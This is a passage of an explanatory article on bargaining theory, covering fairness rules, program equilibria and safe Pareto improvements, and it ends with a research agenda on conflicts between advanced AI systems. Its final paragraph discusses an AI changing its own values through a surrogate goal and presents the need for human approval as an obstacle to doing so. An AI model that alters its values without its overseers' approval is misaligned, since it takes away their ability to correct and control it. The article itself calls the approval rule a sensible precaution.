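When some responders accept anything, the others must reject low offers more often for the policy to work, and so they lose more money. Suppose half of all responders accept any offer, and proposers cannot tell who they are. The others must then accept less than two thirds of the time when a proposer tries to keep $6, and less than 11 percent of the time when a proposer tries to keep $9, to make those attempts unprofitable. If more than five ninths of responders accept anything, a proposer profits by trying to keep $9 even if all the others refuse.

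Random refusal is also wasteful when two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks each should get $5, but B thinks B should get $6 and A $4. If B keeps proposing its division and A accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, B averages just under $5 and A about $3.33.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) suggested a less wasteful rule, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. He would refuse a bargain that gave him 9 and the other player 14, because accepting would encourage others to offer the same. But he would accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other player, who would have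 got 12 from a fair bargain.

Under this rule, A and B could settle on $3.90 for A and $4.90 for B. A can accept because B gets less than the $5 that A considers B's fair share. B can accept because A gets less than the $4 that B considers A's fair share. They waste $1.20, but neither has profited by claiming too much.

In reply, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. A would then get $4 and B $5, so they would waste only $1. A commenter objected that under Armstrong's rule, an agent's idea of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so an agent could be spiteful without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by giving an agent slightly less the more unfair its demand is. A larger penalty discourages false claims more, but it also wastes more when the disagreement is honest. Neither rule saves much if the two sides are far apart.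 If each thinks it deserves $9, each gets at most $1.

These rules don't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has a "magical" way of identifying a fair outcome, because the two sides' payoffs have no common unit. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal version of his idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The agents must also know what the other side really gains from a deal and what alternatives it has. A refusal does little harm to a proposer that can make the same offer to someone else.

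### Programs that read each other

The threat to refuse an unfair offer works only if the other side can see that it is binding. Computer programs could verify such commitments by reading each other's code before they act. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes how this solves the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and otherwise defects.

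With the payoffs used earlier, two such programs stay silent and each player gets 6. A player who submitted any other program would face a program that confesses, and would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. Unlike in a dependency equilibrium, the players don't have to treat their own choice as evidence about the other's.

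In the insist-or-yield game, the program could follow a shared coin toss if the other program is identical, and insist otherwise. Two such programs would average 2 each, and a player who submitted a different program would get at most 1.

One weakness is that two programs with the same purpose may fail to cooperate because of a trivial difference in their code. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. With a small probability, it cooperates without simulating anything, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

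Programs can also help when each side has private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. To do so, it would have to admit inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. The other country could then attack that point, so the first country refuses inspection and they go to war. A conditional program could reveal the information only to a program that would not use it to attack.

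Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support efficient agreements in equilibrium, even where the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules them out for ordinary bargainers. Their result does not contradict the theorem, because they assume that the parties can prove their private information and cannot lie about it. That assumption is plausible for the size of an army, which inspectors can count, but less so for the most a buyer would pay.

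Even when there is no private information, programs don't determine who should yield. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants, A and B, arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

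Suppose each side expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields. Each then submits a program that never yields, and they fail to meet. Each side made the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The two sides could avoid this failure by agreeing to toss a coin, but one of them may refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in Chicken, each player may expect the other to swerve. In the insist-or-yield game, an agent that thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to yield expects more than 2 from insisting, so it would reject the coin toss. Both agents may believe this about each other, and either might pretend to believe it to get better terms.

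A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original game. The players can therefore accept it even if they disagree about who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, the representatives back their decisions with an army, because an unarmed country would be invaded. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

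The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. The table shows the payoffs to the countries, with Aliceland's first.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
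| **Only Aliceland** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions remove the war and change nothing else. If each representative would have made a demand a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off.

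The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also take effect only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could keep its army and invade the other.

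The representatives must really treat a harmless clash as if it were a war, or both sides can end up worse off, as the insist-or-yield game shows. Suppose the agents agree that if both insist, they will get 1 each instead of 0. Insisting now brings 3 if the other yields and 1 if the other insists, while yielding brings 2 or 1. Neither has any reason to yield, so both insist and get 1. They would have averaged 1.5 if a clash had still brought them nothing.

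If payoffs can be transferred like money, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to keep the danger of a clash without wasting what the agents could share. Before they play, A and B sell an outsider a contract that pays 4 if both insist and nothing otherwise. If both insist, they carry out a deal worth 4 in total and give all of it to the outsider. This leaves them with 0 each, so they have the same reasons to insist or yield as before.

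If each agent insists half the time, the contract pays out in a quarter of cases and is worth 1 on average. If the outsider pays 1 for it and the agents split the money equally, each agent's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, the same as with a coin toss. The outsider is making an ordinary bet and may lose money. The outsider must have no influence over how the agents play, and the agents must not commit to a strategy before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also should not learn the price until after they play, because knowing it might change what they expect of each other.

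Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder to agree on which one to adopt, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense. Checking whether the parties keep their commitments is another practical problem. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify only after the event.

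### A guaranteed minimum

Two players who want different safe Pareto improvements face a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can avoid the worst outcomes without first solving it. Each program contains a default, which is how it would have played anyway, and the two programs proceed as follows:

1. They read each other's code and work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
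2. If that outcome is Pareto-optimal, they carry it out.
3. If not, each announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. None of them may be worse for either player than the default outcome.
4. If the two sets overlap, the programs carry out an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players. If the sets don't overlap, they follow their defaults.

In the meeting example, both assistants demand their favourite slot by default. A's program could announce that it will accept any outcome that gives B no more than 1, and B's program could do the same for A. The best outcome that both programs accept gives each assistant 1, so they meet at the third slot.

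A takes little risk by making this announcement. B gets no more than it would have got by giving in completely, so it has no reason to provoke a clash. A might not want to go further, because if it also accepted outcomes that gave B 1.5, B might hold out for one of those and refuse A's favourite.

Under their assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player's best choices always include programs of this kind. If both players use them, each gets at least the lowest payoff it would have in any Pareto-optimal outcome. They also show that some beliefs would lead players to settle for this minimum. In the insist-or-yield game, the minimum is only 1, which an agent can get by yielding. The guarantee matters more when a breakdown would be much worse than giving in, as in a war.

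The result requires that the programs can read each other's code exactly, that the players know each other's payoffs, and that they submit their programs independently. The players must also use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another. The most debatable assumption is that each player is certain the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this assumption is that such punishment would bring no benefit.

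### Open difficulties

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, published an agenda in April 2026 setting out the main open questions about safe Pareto improvements. The agenda mainly concerns conflicts between advanced AI systems, which may be able to make firmer commitments than people. One idea is that two such systems could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

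The agenda identifies a flaw in the 2024 algorithm. The algorithm offers the guaranteed minimum to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. Such an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. Withdrawing the offer from these opponents seems like an easy fix, but researchers have yet to confirm that the proof would still work.

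The assumption about punishment may also fail if agents judge each other by crude signs. An agent might notice only that its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against all such opponents without examining exactly how they would respond to each possible demand. Even an agent that wants to look more closely may be unable to verify how its opponent would have behaved in a different situation.

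Another difficulty is that agents may ask for more because they know that a clash will be less costly. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It considers two conditions that an agent's opponents might require before they take part:

- Participation independence: the agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent takes part.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent demands the same amount as it would have if it had known from the start that its opponent would not take part.

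An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent of a pie from everyone because it expects most opponents to take part, even though it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had expected them to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

It is also unclear what happens when one agent can commit before the other. The proofs assume that the agents choose independently, whereas in a commitment race each side tries to influence the other by committing first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but its researchers still need to check the details.

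Oesterheld has raised the more basic question of why agents should compare an improvement only with their default strategies. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the default it modifies, but an agent might do even better with an entirely different strategy. The 2024 result partly answers this question by allowing any program as the default.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. One such improvement is for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Opponents would then have reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead, and would do less damage if they carried out the threat. But developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against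 other dangers. That rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if it could not reach anyone to ask.
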